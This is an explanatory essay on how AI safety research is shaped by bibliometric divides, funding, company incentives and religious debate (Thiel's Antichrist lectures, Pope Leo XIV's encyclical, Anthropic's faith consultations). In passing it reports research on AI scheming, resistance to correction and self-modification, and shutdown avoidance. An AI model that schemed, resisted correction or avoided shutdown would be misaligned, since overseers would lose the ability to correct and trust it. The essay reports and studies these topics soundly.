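*AI Safety for Everyone* and *Whose Safety?* measure what AI safety researchers have published, and both find that only a small part of it is about catastrophe.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers, found through searches ending in November 2023, and sorts them by the type of risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labeled training data, and the smallest with undesirable behavior, which includes machines that resist correction or modify their own code. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older safety engineering, and that presenting it as a project about extinction may drive away people who could contribute.

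The review's conclusion depends partly on its search method. The search terms included "robust", which brought in many papers by statisticians and engineers who may never have thought of themselves as working on AI safety. The search also excluded LessWrong and most work that had not been peer reviewed, which is where people worried about extinction often publish. The review is therefore good evidence that a large body of ordinary safety research exists, but much weaker evidence about what self-described AI safety researchers do.

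Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, define safety research more narrowly, as work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. They had language models classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). The table shows how the 2,182 safety papers divide among some of the main topics, including red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

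| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Agent foundations | 37 | 1.7% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, combined | 28 | 1.3% |

MIRI's old specialty accounts for fewer than 2% of the papers. The topics closest to the field's public warnings are rarer still, which surprised Silva and Oduro. But each paper counts under only one topic, so an interpretability paper aimed at catching a deceptive superintelligence appears only in the first row. Companies and nonprofits also publish much of their work on scheming and control outside these conferences. The figures show what researchers can get through peer review, which is mostly work on existing models. About 94% of the safety papers rely on automated measurements.

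*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the community behind such work turns moral claims into technical solutions. Its opening example is a student who joins a reading group, encounters these ideas online and goes to work for an AI company. The student may work entirely on interpretability or training, for reasons that a count of papers would not show.

### Safety and ethics researchers

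Researchers who study discrimination, privacy and other present harms mostly belong to a separate field, usually called AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation by mapping co-authorship. They selected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified them by keywords.

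Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Only 9.5% of the papers used keywords from both fields, and 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a field rose to 90.7%. The separation was far greater than in randomly shuffled networks.

The two fields are divided, but less sharply than the headline figure suggests. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. It is also unsurprising that the fields are more divided than random shuffling would produce, because specialists in any two subjects mostly write with colleagues in their own subject. Another pair of neighboring fields, such as computer security and privacy, would be a better comparison.

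Roytburg and Miller attribute the division to two complaints. Ethics researchers say work on remote risks diverts money and talent from people whom AI is already harming. Safety researchers find calls for justice too vague to build into a system. Only the first complaint has much to do with the apocalypse. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL argument, which traces AI safety to eugenics, has made the quarrel more bitter.

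The fields also differ over methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Technical researchers tended to value studies of human subjects less than others did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. Respondents mostly blamed the shortage of such studies on a lack of time, money and access to participants. One interviewee complained that colleagues were obsessed with reducing everything to a single number. Most of the study's participants came through a conference that tries to bring the two fields together, so the divide may be wider among researchers in general.

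Silva and Oduro, whose main subject is anti-Black racism, think the division between AI safety and AI ethics determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe. Only 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of this difference comes from how the papers were classified, because Silva and Oduro's instructions usually assigned research on social bias to ethics. They acknowledge this and also checked the vocabulary of each abstract separately. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

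Silva and Oduro conclude that researchers separate catastrophe from bias according to who gets hurt rather than how badly. Their counts don't establish this, because people who fear extinction expect it to kill everyone and so have an obvious reason to call it worse than bias. Their better evidence concerns harm caused by safety measures. Several studies found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, worked badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers published these findings as ethics research, so an engineer who reads only safety papers could miss a fault in a safety measure.

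### Money, methods and companies

Ordinary explanations account for much of what AI safety researchers have studied since 2016. The arrival of capable language models fits the timing best. In Silva and Oduro's data, safety papers jumped from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, soon after ChatGPT gave researchers something to experiment on. Apocalyptic talk about AI was already decades old, so it can't by itself explain the timing of the jump. But the best-known public warnings also came in the spring of 2023, and some researchers may have responded to those.

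Fujimura's idea of doable problems helps explain which topics grew. A student can study the inside of a small language model on modest equipment and get a result within months. In a passage quoted in *Transformer*, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explain the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability by saying that students need advisors, funders need people to fund, and "There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls that enthusiasm misguided and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them.

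Companies also have commercial reasons to favor some topics, such as red-teaming and alignment training, which make a chatbot easier to sell. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would become faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. If that is typical, companies publish less about catastrophe than their researchers know or suspect.

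Funding is harder to treat as a rival explanation. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research, so most organizations in the field depend on donors who worry about transformative AI. Those donors gave money because they had accepted the warnings, so any influence their money had is also due to the warnings. The same applies to the FTX Future Fund, which put large sums into the field in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.

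None of these explanations works well for the period before 2015, when the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had little money, no capable models, no product to sell, and problems that hardly anyone could work on. The expectation of a sudden and final event explains why it studied the ultimate goals of an all-powerful machine and wanted proofs instead of experiments. That expectation also helps explain MIRI's later secrecy, which made its research even harder for other people to do.

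Christiano also took the risk of catastrophe seriously, but he expected AI to improve more gradually, which would leave time to learn from mistakes. He chose experiments, including the early work on training models with human feedback. This suggests that the choice of problems depended more on how suddenly researchers expected a catastrophe to happen than on how many people they expected it to kill. Personal taste may have contributed too. Soares wrote that most people at MIRI liked foundational questions, and that many already did when they arrived. That taste may have made it easier for them to believe that mathematical logic could prevent a catastrophe.

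Religious or magical imagery is harder to credit with shaping research priorities than the expectation itself. A wish granted by a genie can't be taken back, so someone who thinks of AI as a genie may look for the perfect wish, which is roughly what coherent extrapolated volition was supposed to be. But Yudkowsky also had an argument about self-rewriting machines that would have led him to much the same research without the genie imagery.

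Apocalyptic expectations may have more influence today on how researchers interpret their results. Critics of research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, compare it to the ape-language studies of the 1970s, when researchers badly wanted to find that apes could talk. In a paper that Transformer quotes, the critics warn that people worried about AI may read too much into behavior that looks rogue, especially when the same few people write most of the papers. Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving transcripts of a model's behavior to judges who don't know which experiment they came from, and by recruiting some of those judges from outside AI safety.

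## Peter Thiel, Pope Leo XIV and theology in AI policy

Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton used religious language about AI figuratively, but in 2025 and 2026 two prominent Christians brought sincerely held religious doctrine into arguments about AI policy. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks that people who want to restrain AI are helping to prepare the way for the Antichrist. Pope Leo XIV thinks AI needs restraint, and he made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching.

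### Thiel's argument

In September 2025, Thiel gave four private lectures in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. Recordings leaked, and Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that he called himself a "small-o orthodox Christian" and a "humble classical liberal".

Thiel argues, roughly, that people who fear a catastrophe want somebody to keep them safe. Nuclear weapons, climate change and AI threaten every country at once, so in his view the obvious protector is a world government. Such a government would have no rivals to check it, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Thiel equates it with the reign of the Antichrist, the enemy of Christ whom many Christians expect before the end of the world, and he fears that it will arrive this century. He draws on several passages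 from the New Testament.

| Passage | Content | Thiel's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Matthew 24:6 | Jesus tells his disciples that they will hear of wars and rumors of wars, and not to be alarmed | The Antichrist will gain power "by talking about Armageddon non-stop" |
| 1 Thessalonians 5:3 | Paul warns of sudden destruction at a time when people are talking of "peace and safety" | The Antichrist will promise both |
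| 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7 | Something, in Greek the *katechon*, is holding back the "man of lawlessness" | The United States is the natural candidate for the *katechon*, and also for the Antichrist's world state |
| Revelation 13:16–17 | Nobody can buy or sell without the mark of the beast | Tax treaties, sanctions and the international payments network make it hard to hide money from governments |

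The first two passages mention neither the Antichrist nor a government. The word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, which say that many antichrists have already come. Later Christians merged these figures into one, so Thiel follows an old tradition in combining the texts. Some scholars also think Paul's phrase "peace and safety" mocked a Roman imperial slogan, which would support a political reading. But people who combine passages this freely can make them fit almost any opponent, including the papacy, which Martin Luther was sure they described.

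Thiel might also seem to fail his own test about Armageddon, since he lectured for seven hours about the end times. He could answer that he isn't asking for power to prevent it. He refused to give his audience a "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist and told them to think for themselves. But he did say that people have choices to make, which makes him an avertive apocalypticist. Like the AI safety researchers he criticizes, he believes that a catastrophe may come within decades and that human action can stop it.

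### Why he named Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Marc Andreessen called AI safety an apocalypse cult, and Thiel linked its best-known writers to the Antichrist. In his first lecture, Thiel said the Antichrist of earlier centuries would have been an evil scientist like Dr. Strangelove. The modern one would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. In the second lecture, he called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he said, they want a world government to stop science.

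*Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel thinks the legionnaires are naive rather than wicked. In his view, they are foot soldiers who do not know whom they serve, and they help to build the treaties and regulators that a future tyrant would need.

Bostrom has at least written about something like a world government. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he argued that some future invention might let a few people destroy civilization, and that only far more intensive policing and stronger global governance could then reliably prevent it. His argument was conditional on such an invention being possible, and he acknowledged that these powers would themselves be dangerous.

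The charge fits Yudkowsky less well. Around the time of the lectures, he wrote in *The Atlantic* that an international treaty should stop the race to superintelligence by restraining every company at once. Such a treaty would halt one technology and leave the governments that signed it separate. But some of Thiel's worry remains, because someone would have to inspect data centers worldwide to enforce the treaty.

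Thiel began funding Yudkowsky's work at the Singularity Institute in 2005, according to a book about Sam Altman that Gizmodo quotes, and the next year he helped launch its Singularity Summit at Stanford with Ray Kurzweil. At the time, Yudkowsky still hoped to build a safe superintelligence himself, but by 2025 he wanted governments to stop everyone from building one. That change probably explains the break between them better than theology does, since an investor who dislikes regulation can support the first plan but not the second.

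The argument does not depend on the Bible. In a 2025 interview with The New York Times, Thiel said that people who worry about existential risks should also worry about a totalitarian world state. Many existential risk researchers already do. By their definition, a permanent worldwide tyranny is an existential risk even if it kills no one, because it would ruin humanity's prospects. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, the economist Bryan Caplan warned that a world government would make lasting totalitarianism more likely.

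In this secular form, the dispute is about a trade-off. Suppose a treaty lowers the probability of extinction by *a* and raises the probability of permanent tyranny by *b*. Considering only those two outcomes, it is worth having if

*a* × (badness of extinction) > *b* × (badness of tyranny)

If, for illustration, a treaty lowers the risk of extinction by four percentage points and raises the risk of tyranny by one, it is worthwhile unless the tyranny would be more than four times as bad as extinction. People can argue about each of these quantities, and the treaty's designers can try to reduce the risk of tyranny by limiting what inspectors may do. But calling the tyranny the Antichrist's makes its badness practically unlimited, so even a tiny increase in its probability outweighs everything else, which is the reasoning of Pascal's wager again, this time used against AI safety.

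### Replies from Rome

Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. According to *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026), the organizers were the Cluny Institute, housed at the Catholic University of America, and an Italian cultural association with ties to the far right. These sessions were private too. The fullest public version of his later argument is an essay he wrote with Sam Wolfe that summer for the Christian magazine *First Things*. In the essay, the Antichrist appears as a benevolent administrator who talks about safety and ethics.

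Catholic writers answered Thiel before he had begun speaking. Paolo Benanti, a priest who has advised two popes on technology, called him a "political theologian" at the center of Silicon Valley, whose ideas take Western individualism, competition and faith in progress to an extreme. An article in *Avvenire*, a newspaper owned by the Italian bishops' conference, argued that Thiel "does not believe humanity can be redeemed" and wants a "superplutocracy" to protect people from the Antichrist. The claim that he wants a superplutocracy is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which he fears concentrated power, including American power. *Avvenire* also objected that his Antichrist could be anyone who sets limits to progress. This objection is stronger, because a description that fits climate activists, tax officials and AI researchers doesn't help a Christian identify the Antichrist.

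Catholic teaching poses a further problem for Thiel. According to the Catechism of the Catholic Church, the Antichrist's deception begins whenever people claim they can fulfill within history a hope that only God can fulfill beyond it. A world government that promised lasting peace might fit this description, but a company that promised to end death and suffering with superintelligence would fit it at least as easily. Thiel's theory covers the second case much less fully.

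Thiel and Wolfe rely heavily on Pope Benedict XVI, though he is an awkward source for their argument. His 2009 encyclical *Caritas in Veritate* called for "a true world political authority" that would be bound by law and leave decisions to lower levels where possible. He evidently did not think that worldwide authority inherently belonged to the Antichrist.

Their other main source is *A Short Story of the Antichrist* (1900), by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. It supports them on one important point, since Solovyov's Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who unites the world by promising peace. He wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted, until an old monk exposes him by asking what he believes about Christ. But he isn't a Luddite, and his chief assistant is a magician who has mastered the latest Western science. He is also a rich capitalist and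 artillery expert with friends in finance and the military, which fits Thiel, a co-founder of the defense contractor Palantir, better than it fits Yudkowsky.

### Whether the lectures changed policy

Thiel opposed regulation on political and economic grounds for decades before he opposed it on religious ones. Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Palantir benefits from light oversight of surveillance technology, and Thiel has an interest in several AI companies that benefit from light oversight of AI. His argument could still be correct even though it serves his interests, and Lichtenberg accepts that he has thought seriously about theology for many years. But since Thiel already held the position that his theology supports, the lectures seem to have changed the language he uses to defend it more than the position itself.

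There is little evidence that the lectures changed anyone else's position. Neither Bove nor Lichtenberg mentions a law, an executive order or a vote that they influenced. Thiel has political influence because he backed Donald Trump early and paid for much of J.D. Vance's Senate campaign, but that influence is older than the lectures and rests largely on money. Trump was making a different argument when he called fears about AI a "hoax" in September 2026. Thiel thinks that fear of AI could lead to tyranny even if the danger is real.

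The clearest political response came in Italy, where members of parliament condemned Thiel's "scandalous ideas" and demanded more openness about the government's dealings with Palantir, which he co-founded.

Lichtenberg thinks the theology does harm by closing the debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with servants of the Antichrist. This is slightly overstated, since Thiel considers the servants unwitting, and people can try to persuade someone who is merely mistaken. Still, a legislator who accepted Thiel's theory would have little reason to ask whether a particular safety test was cheap or useful, because a test that worked better would help the Antichrist more.

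### *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* ("magnificent humanity") at the Vatican on May 25, 2026. Soon after his election in 2025, he said he took his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the industrial revolution. He expected AI to raise similar questions about dignity, justice and labor.

The encyclical is about 40,000 words long, and its central demand is that people "disarm" AI. Leo wants to free AI from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", as Scientific American quotes him, but he does not ask people to reject it. At the presentation he compared the demand to the Church's long campaign against nuclear weapons and said he had chosen so strong a word deliberately. According to Tangermann, in *Eating and Having Cake*, Leo also writes about "new digital slaveries" and AI's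 carbon footprint. Most of these are harms that companies and governments do to people with AI, and some are already happening.

Pope Leo XIV thus used the vocabulary of arms control for his main demand. He belongs to the order of Saint Augustine, who was wary of apocalyptic prediction, and the Catholic Church has largely kept that wariness. In this case, at least, Leo sounded less apocalyptic than many of the engineers, though he had the strongest claim to religious language.

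Leo's position on slowing AI down is less definite than the word "disarm" may suggest. *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, notes that he was talking about a pause long before the public arguments of September 2026. But people use "pause" in different senses. In December 2025, Leo urged an audience to "pause and reflect" on how AI might affect children, meaning that they should think before they act. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month halt to the most advanced training, which someone could oppose while agreeing with the pope.

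Leo states flatly in paragraph 99 that "so-called artificial intelligences" have no experiences and no body, that they "do not feel joy or pain", and that they have no moral conscience. A language model has no living body, but concluding from this that it feels nothing requires assuming that only living bodies can feel. Catholic theologians have a reason to assume this, because they traditionally regard the soul as what makes a body alive, and sensation as something that body and soul do together. Readers who don't share that view of the soul will need another argument.

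### Olah at the Vatican

Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of AI models, spoke at the presentation. Fortune (2026) described him as a self-declared atheist and a billionaire, and a senior Vatican source told the National Catholic Reporter that the Vatican did not usually invite outsiders to such events.

Elizabeth Dias, who covers religion for The New York Times, reported on September 29 how Anthropic co-founder Olah came to take part in the launch of Pope Leo XIV's AI encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. Hale (2026) retells her account in *NYT: Anthropic Nearly Walked Out on Pope Leo XIV’s AI Encyclical*. Vatican officials approached Anthropic because it seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny invited its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah went instead. Days before the event, Olah read an advance copy, objected to what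 Leo had written about consciousness, and proposed that Anthropic withdraw. Two participants told Dias that Olah and his team then privately urged the pope's advisers to take the possibility of conscious machines seriously. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) adds that Olah took part despite the disagreement because he felt responsible for voicing his concerns. Both articles rely on Dias's report, so they don't independently confirm it.

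Hale, a Catholic commentator who admires the pope, treats this as a technology company's attempt to edit Church doctrine. Olah's team reportedly made a milder request, asking advisers to take a possibility seriously rather than to delete a paragraph. But the team made it privately and just before publication, presumably hoping the text would change. Leo kept the passage and publicly thanked Olah for coming.

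Olah made his disagreement fairly plain in his speech, which Anthropic published as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026). He said his team keeps finding internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", but that he did not know what this meant. His caution was justified. A model that predicts human writing needs some internal representation of grief to predict what a grieving person will write, whether or not it feels anything, so Olah's findings and paragraph 99 could both be true.

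Olah said people most needed to hear from the Church on three subjects: the global poor, who may lose work to AI without sharing in its profits; what a flourishing human life would look like once AI is everywhere; and the nature of AI models. Although he is a prominent safety researcher and was speaking in an unusually religious setting for his field, he did not mention extinction or loss of control.

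Hale nevertheless heard religious language in the speech. Olah had said that AI models "are made from us, from our words" and compared training one to bringing a fictional character to life. Hale thought this echoed the Gospel of John, in which the Word becomes flesh, and objected to describing a commercial product that way. He allowed that Olah may not have intended the echo. Olah grew up evangelical, so he would probably have recognized it, but the remark is also a plain description of how developers train language models on human writing.

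### Consultations with faith leaders

The Vatican speech was part of a larger effort. In late March 2026 Anthropic invited about 15 Christian leaders to its headquarters for a two-day meeting and a private dinner with senior researchers, according to Washington Post reporting carried by Business Report (2026). They were Catholics and Protestants from churches, universities and business. Anthropic's staff asked them how to guide the moral development of its model, Claude, and how the model should respond to grieving users. The group also discussed whether Claude could be a "child of God".

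Movieguide's *Will Giving AI Chatbots Spiritual Guidelines Really Make a Difference?* reports that one topic discussed was what attitude Claude should have toward the possibility of being shut off. Alignment researchers have studied shutdown for years because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before it reaches that goal. Religious thinkers have much older ideas about how to accept death calmly. It is not yet clear whether those ideas can help train a model, but researchers could test this by training models in different ways and comparing how they behave when someone tries to shut them down.

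Anthropic later consulted people of other faiths. By May it had met scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, not all of which it named, according to *AI道德需要宗教帮助？* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of an Associated Press report. OpenAI and Meta have also had contact with the Vatican or similar institutions.

Participants were mostly impressed. One wrote for the network AI and Faith that staff were visibly pained by how some users abused Claude, and that one staff member admitted they could not answer the big questions alone. Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026) quotes DZ Kalman, a fellow at Harvard, who hoped that Silicon Valley would stop treating religious wisdom as "niche and divisive". *The Coming Flood* (Kadous, 2026) goes further and describes an emerging alliance of faith traditions and some technology companies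 against materialism, individualism and unfettered capitalism. Anthropic is a surprising opponent of unfettered capitalism, since by some estimates it was worth about $900 billion that spring.

Critics object to the view of religion behind the meetings. *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, replies that religion is not a set of rules that engineers can extract from the way people live. He thinks treating it as one favors religions centered on scripture, such as Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and distorts those whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics.

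The Catholic Herald mentions that Olah was interested in how an imitation of the sacrament of Confession might affect a model's understanding of itself. For a Catholic, Confession is a meeting with God in which a priest grants forgiveness for sins. Without God, the priest's authority or any sins, the imitation would be a technique for getting a system to admit mistakes, which might be useful but would take little from Catholicism except the name.

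Averaging also has a logical problem, even if every tradition could state its views as rules. Three equal groups might disagree about whether a patient may refuse a feeding tube.

| Group | May patients refuse medical treatment? | Is a feeding tube medical treatment? | May patients refuse a feeding tube? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No, it is basic care that everyone must accept | No |
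| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but a chatbot that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself. Its designers would have to decide which questions matter most, and that decision would be their own rather than humanity's average. Altman was speaking loosely, and no company is known to train a model by taking such votes, but the example shows why inviting more religions can't by itself settle the hardest questions.

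### Who gains credibility

Anthropic had obvious reasons to want religious support in 2026. It was in conflict with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and President Trump's technology allies accused it of seeking rules that would harm smaller companies. *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, reports that some of the Christians at the March meeting wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at the center and attended the meeting, decided that the staff were sincere. They may well have been, but Anthropic could still benefit from being associated with the pope.

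The Vatican also benefited, because having an expert from a leading laboratory beside him made Leo harder to dismiss as a clergyman who didn't understand the technology. Green told a reporter that Olah was "probably the right person" to choose from the whole industry, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?* Green had been Anthropic's guest two months earlier, and several of the people journalists asked about the company's religious outreach had also taken part in it.

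Wagman (2026) treated the agreement itself as evidence, suggesting that the pope and the AI industry might have noticed something governments had missed. Agreement is good evidence if both sides reached their views separately and know the subject. Here one side had spent months consulting religious thinkers, and the Church's expertise is in ethics, not machine learning. Their public disagreement over consciousness is more reassuring, since it suggests neither was simply repeating the other.

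Olah told the audience that every leading laboratory, including his own, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, so the world needs outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". Anthropic has made it harder for the religious scholars to play this role. According to Hale's summary of the Times report, many of them had signed nondisclosure agreements. After an April dinner at an expensive San Francisco restaurant, guests went home with a handwritten note, a coffee mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The theologian David Decosimo criticized the combination of secrecy and lavish hospitality. The agreements matter more than the gifts, because a critic who has promised not to reveal what a company showed them can't publicly explain what is wrong with it.

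Other critics suspected marketing. A writer for Gizmodo called Anthropic's interest in the welfare of AI "part moral soul-searching, part marketing", but thought it worthwhile to treat chatbots with respect. Olah's threat to withdraw is hard to explain if the meetings were only advertising, because a company that cared only about publicity would have kept its place beside the pope and said nothing about paragraph 99.

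Scientists had used the word "religion" to dismiss AI safety warnings as unscientific, but the pope made concern about AI look more respectable, at least to Catholics. Nobody has measured this effect. A pollster could do so by asking Catholics and non-Catholics to judge the same proposal for regulating AI, after telling a random half of each group that the pope supports it.

### Opposite conclusions about restraint

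Thiel and Leo are both Christians, and both fear that a small group may use technology, or the fear of it, to rule everyone else. Thiel expects this threat to come from regulators and wants to restrain them, while Leo expects it to come from the people who own the technology and wants to restrain those who build it. Christian belief evidently doesn't settle which side a person takes, so calling a position on AI religious isn't enough to explain it.

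Thiel said in San Francisco that he worried Vice President Vance, a Catholic, was too close to the pope, and that he hoped the two would clash more because he feared a union of church and empire. Lichtenberg reports that Thiel has since extended his argument to Leo himself, casting him as another unwitting helper of the Antichrist because he is open to regulation. When the Vatican announced Olah's part in the launch, Associated Press' *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encyclical* (2026) suggested that the pope's position on AI would become a new source of friction with the Trump administration.

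Thiel and Leo disagree mainly about enforcement. Somebody would have to disarm AI, and Thiel thinks that anyone strong enough to disarm every company and country would be strong enough to enslave them. Leo's comparison with nuclear weapons offers a partial test of that fear. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, many people thought that only a world government could prevent another nuclear war. The United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union refused. Over the following decades, frightened governments instead negotiated treaties, inspections and a direct teletype link between Washington and Moscow. Eighty years of talk about Armageddon have produced neither a world government nor disarmament.

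## Attempts to warn without religious language

Thiel and Leo meant their religious language sincerely, but most people who warn about AI don't intend a religious message, and many would rather not sound as if they did. Avoiding religious language only partly helps them, because the claim that everyone may soon die sounds religious in almost any wording. Jacob Coxon used no religious imagery when he left Anthropic, yet a critic called such warnings millenarian.

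Someone who believes the danger is extreme can talk about smaller dangers, or treat the worry as an engineering problem, as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did with its example of a cleaning robot. They can mention extinction but leave out other claims that listeners might dispute. They can state their whole conclusion bluntly and accept the ridicule. Or they can present the danger as uncertain, support it with evidence, and distance themselves from people who sound more extreme.

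Nate Soares thinks people too often focus on the smaller dangers when warning about AI. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really believed. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. The story can't be checked because the official is unnamed, but it illustrates how speakers can misjudge what their listeners will find strange.

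### Twenty-two words

The extinction statement of May 30, 2023 is the shortest of the well-known warnings. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, asked people to agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't mention how, when or with what likelihood AI might kill everyone, and it proposed no policy. Its preamble was more than twice as long, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks.

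Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed about the details could all sign. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. More than 350 people signed at first. Few people at the leading AI companies had signed the Future of Life Institute's pause letter two months earlier, and Sam Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, drily observed that the new 22-word statement was hardly more nuanced but no longer called for a pause.

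The signers also included the environmentalist Bill McKibben, a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities. Meta's leaders did not sign. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had admitted their fears only in private. Its cleverest feature was probably that it made speaking publicly safer, since a researcher who worries about looking like a crank risks much less by signing a sentence alongside hundreds of respected people.

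The statement's comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war are also well chosen, since governments already spend money on preventing both and nobody thinks of that work as religious. However, the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further than the statement by putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". This is a claim about the size of the danger, but the signers had agreed only about its priority.

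The omissions had drawbacks. Meyer thought the lack of detail attracted company heads because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about what corporations are doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The careful wording didn't end the comparisons with religion either, and within weeks The Washington Post was quoting critics who made them.

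### The conclusion in the title

Yudkowsky and Soares considered the 2023 statement an insufficient warning, according to SuperSummary's guide to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky had also refused to sign the pause letter, explaining in TIME that it understated the danger and asked for too little. In the book, published in September 2025, they write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die," and add that they are not exaggerating.

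AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains how the book defends so much certainty. The book distinguishes "hard calls", such as which moves a strong chess program will play, from "easy calls", such as whether it will beat a human. It claims to know the outcome of building such an AI, but not how events will lead there. This avoids predicting details, which prophets most often get wrong, but it also leaves critics with little to check in advance. The "if" in the title is deliberate, and the last part of the book discusses how people could stop, citing the Cold War and the ozone layer as dangers that humanity has handled well.

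Soares argues that bluntness works because listeners will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. He also thinks that modest requests make extreme warnings less believable. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to say openly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law, but Soares thought people had sensed something "fishy" about responding to a threat of extinction with paperwork. He concedes that the veto fits both views equally well.

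He puts more weight on the endorsements for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. Even if these seven had been a random sample, the share of such people who would praise it could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

The book reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reports that its endorsers ranged from the economist Ben Bernanke to Steve Bannon, and that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI was asking for $6 million in donations in the same post, which gave it an incentive to describe the reception favorably, but it acknowledged that journalists' reactions were polarized. Yudkowsky and Soares collect remarks about superintelligence by politicians of both parties in *Will elected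 officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the book's website. The remarks date from the summer of 2025, before the book was on sale, so they are evidence of a potential audience for the book rather than of its influence.

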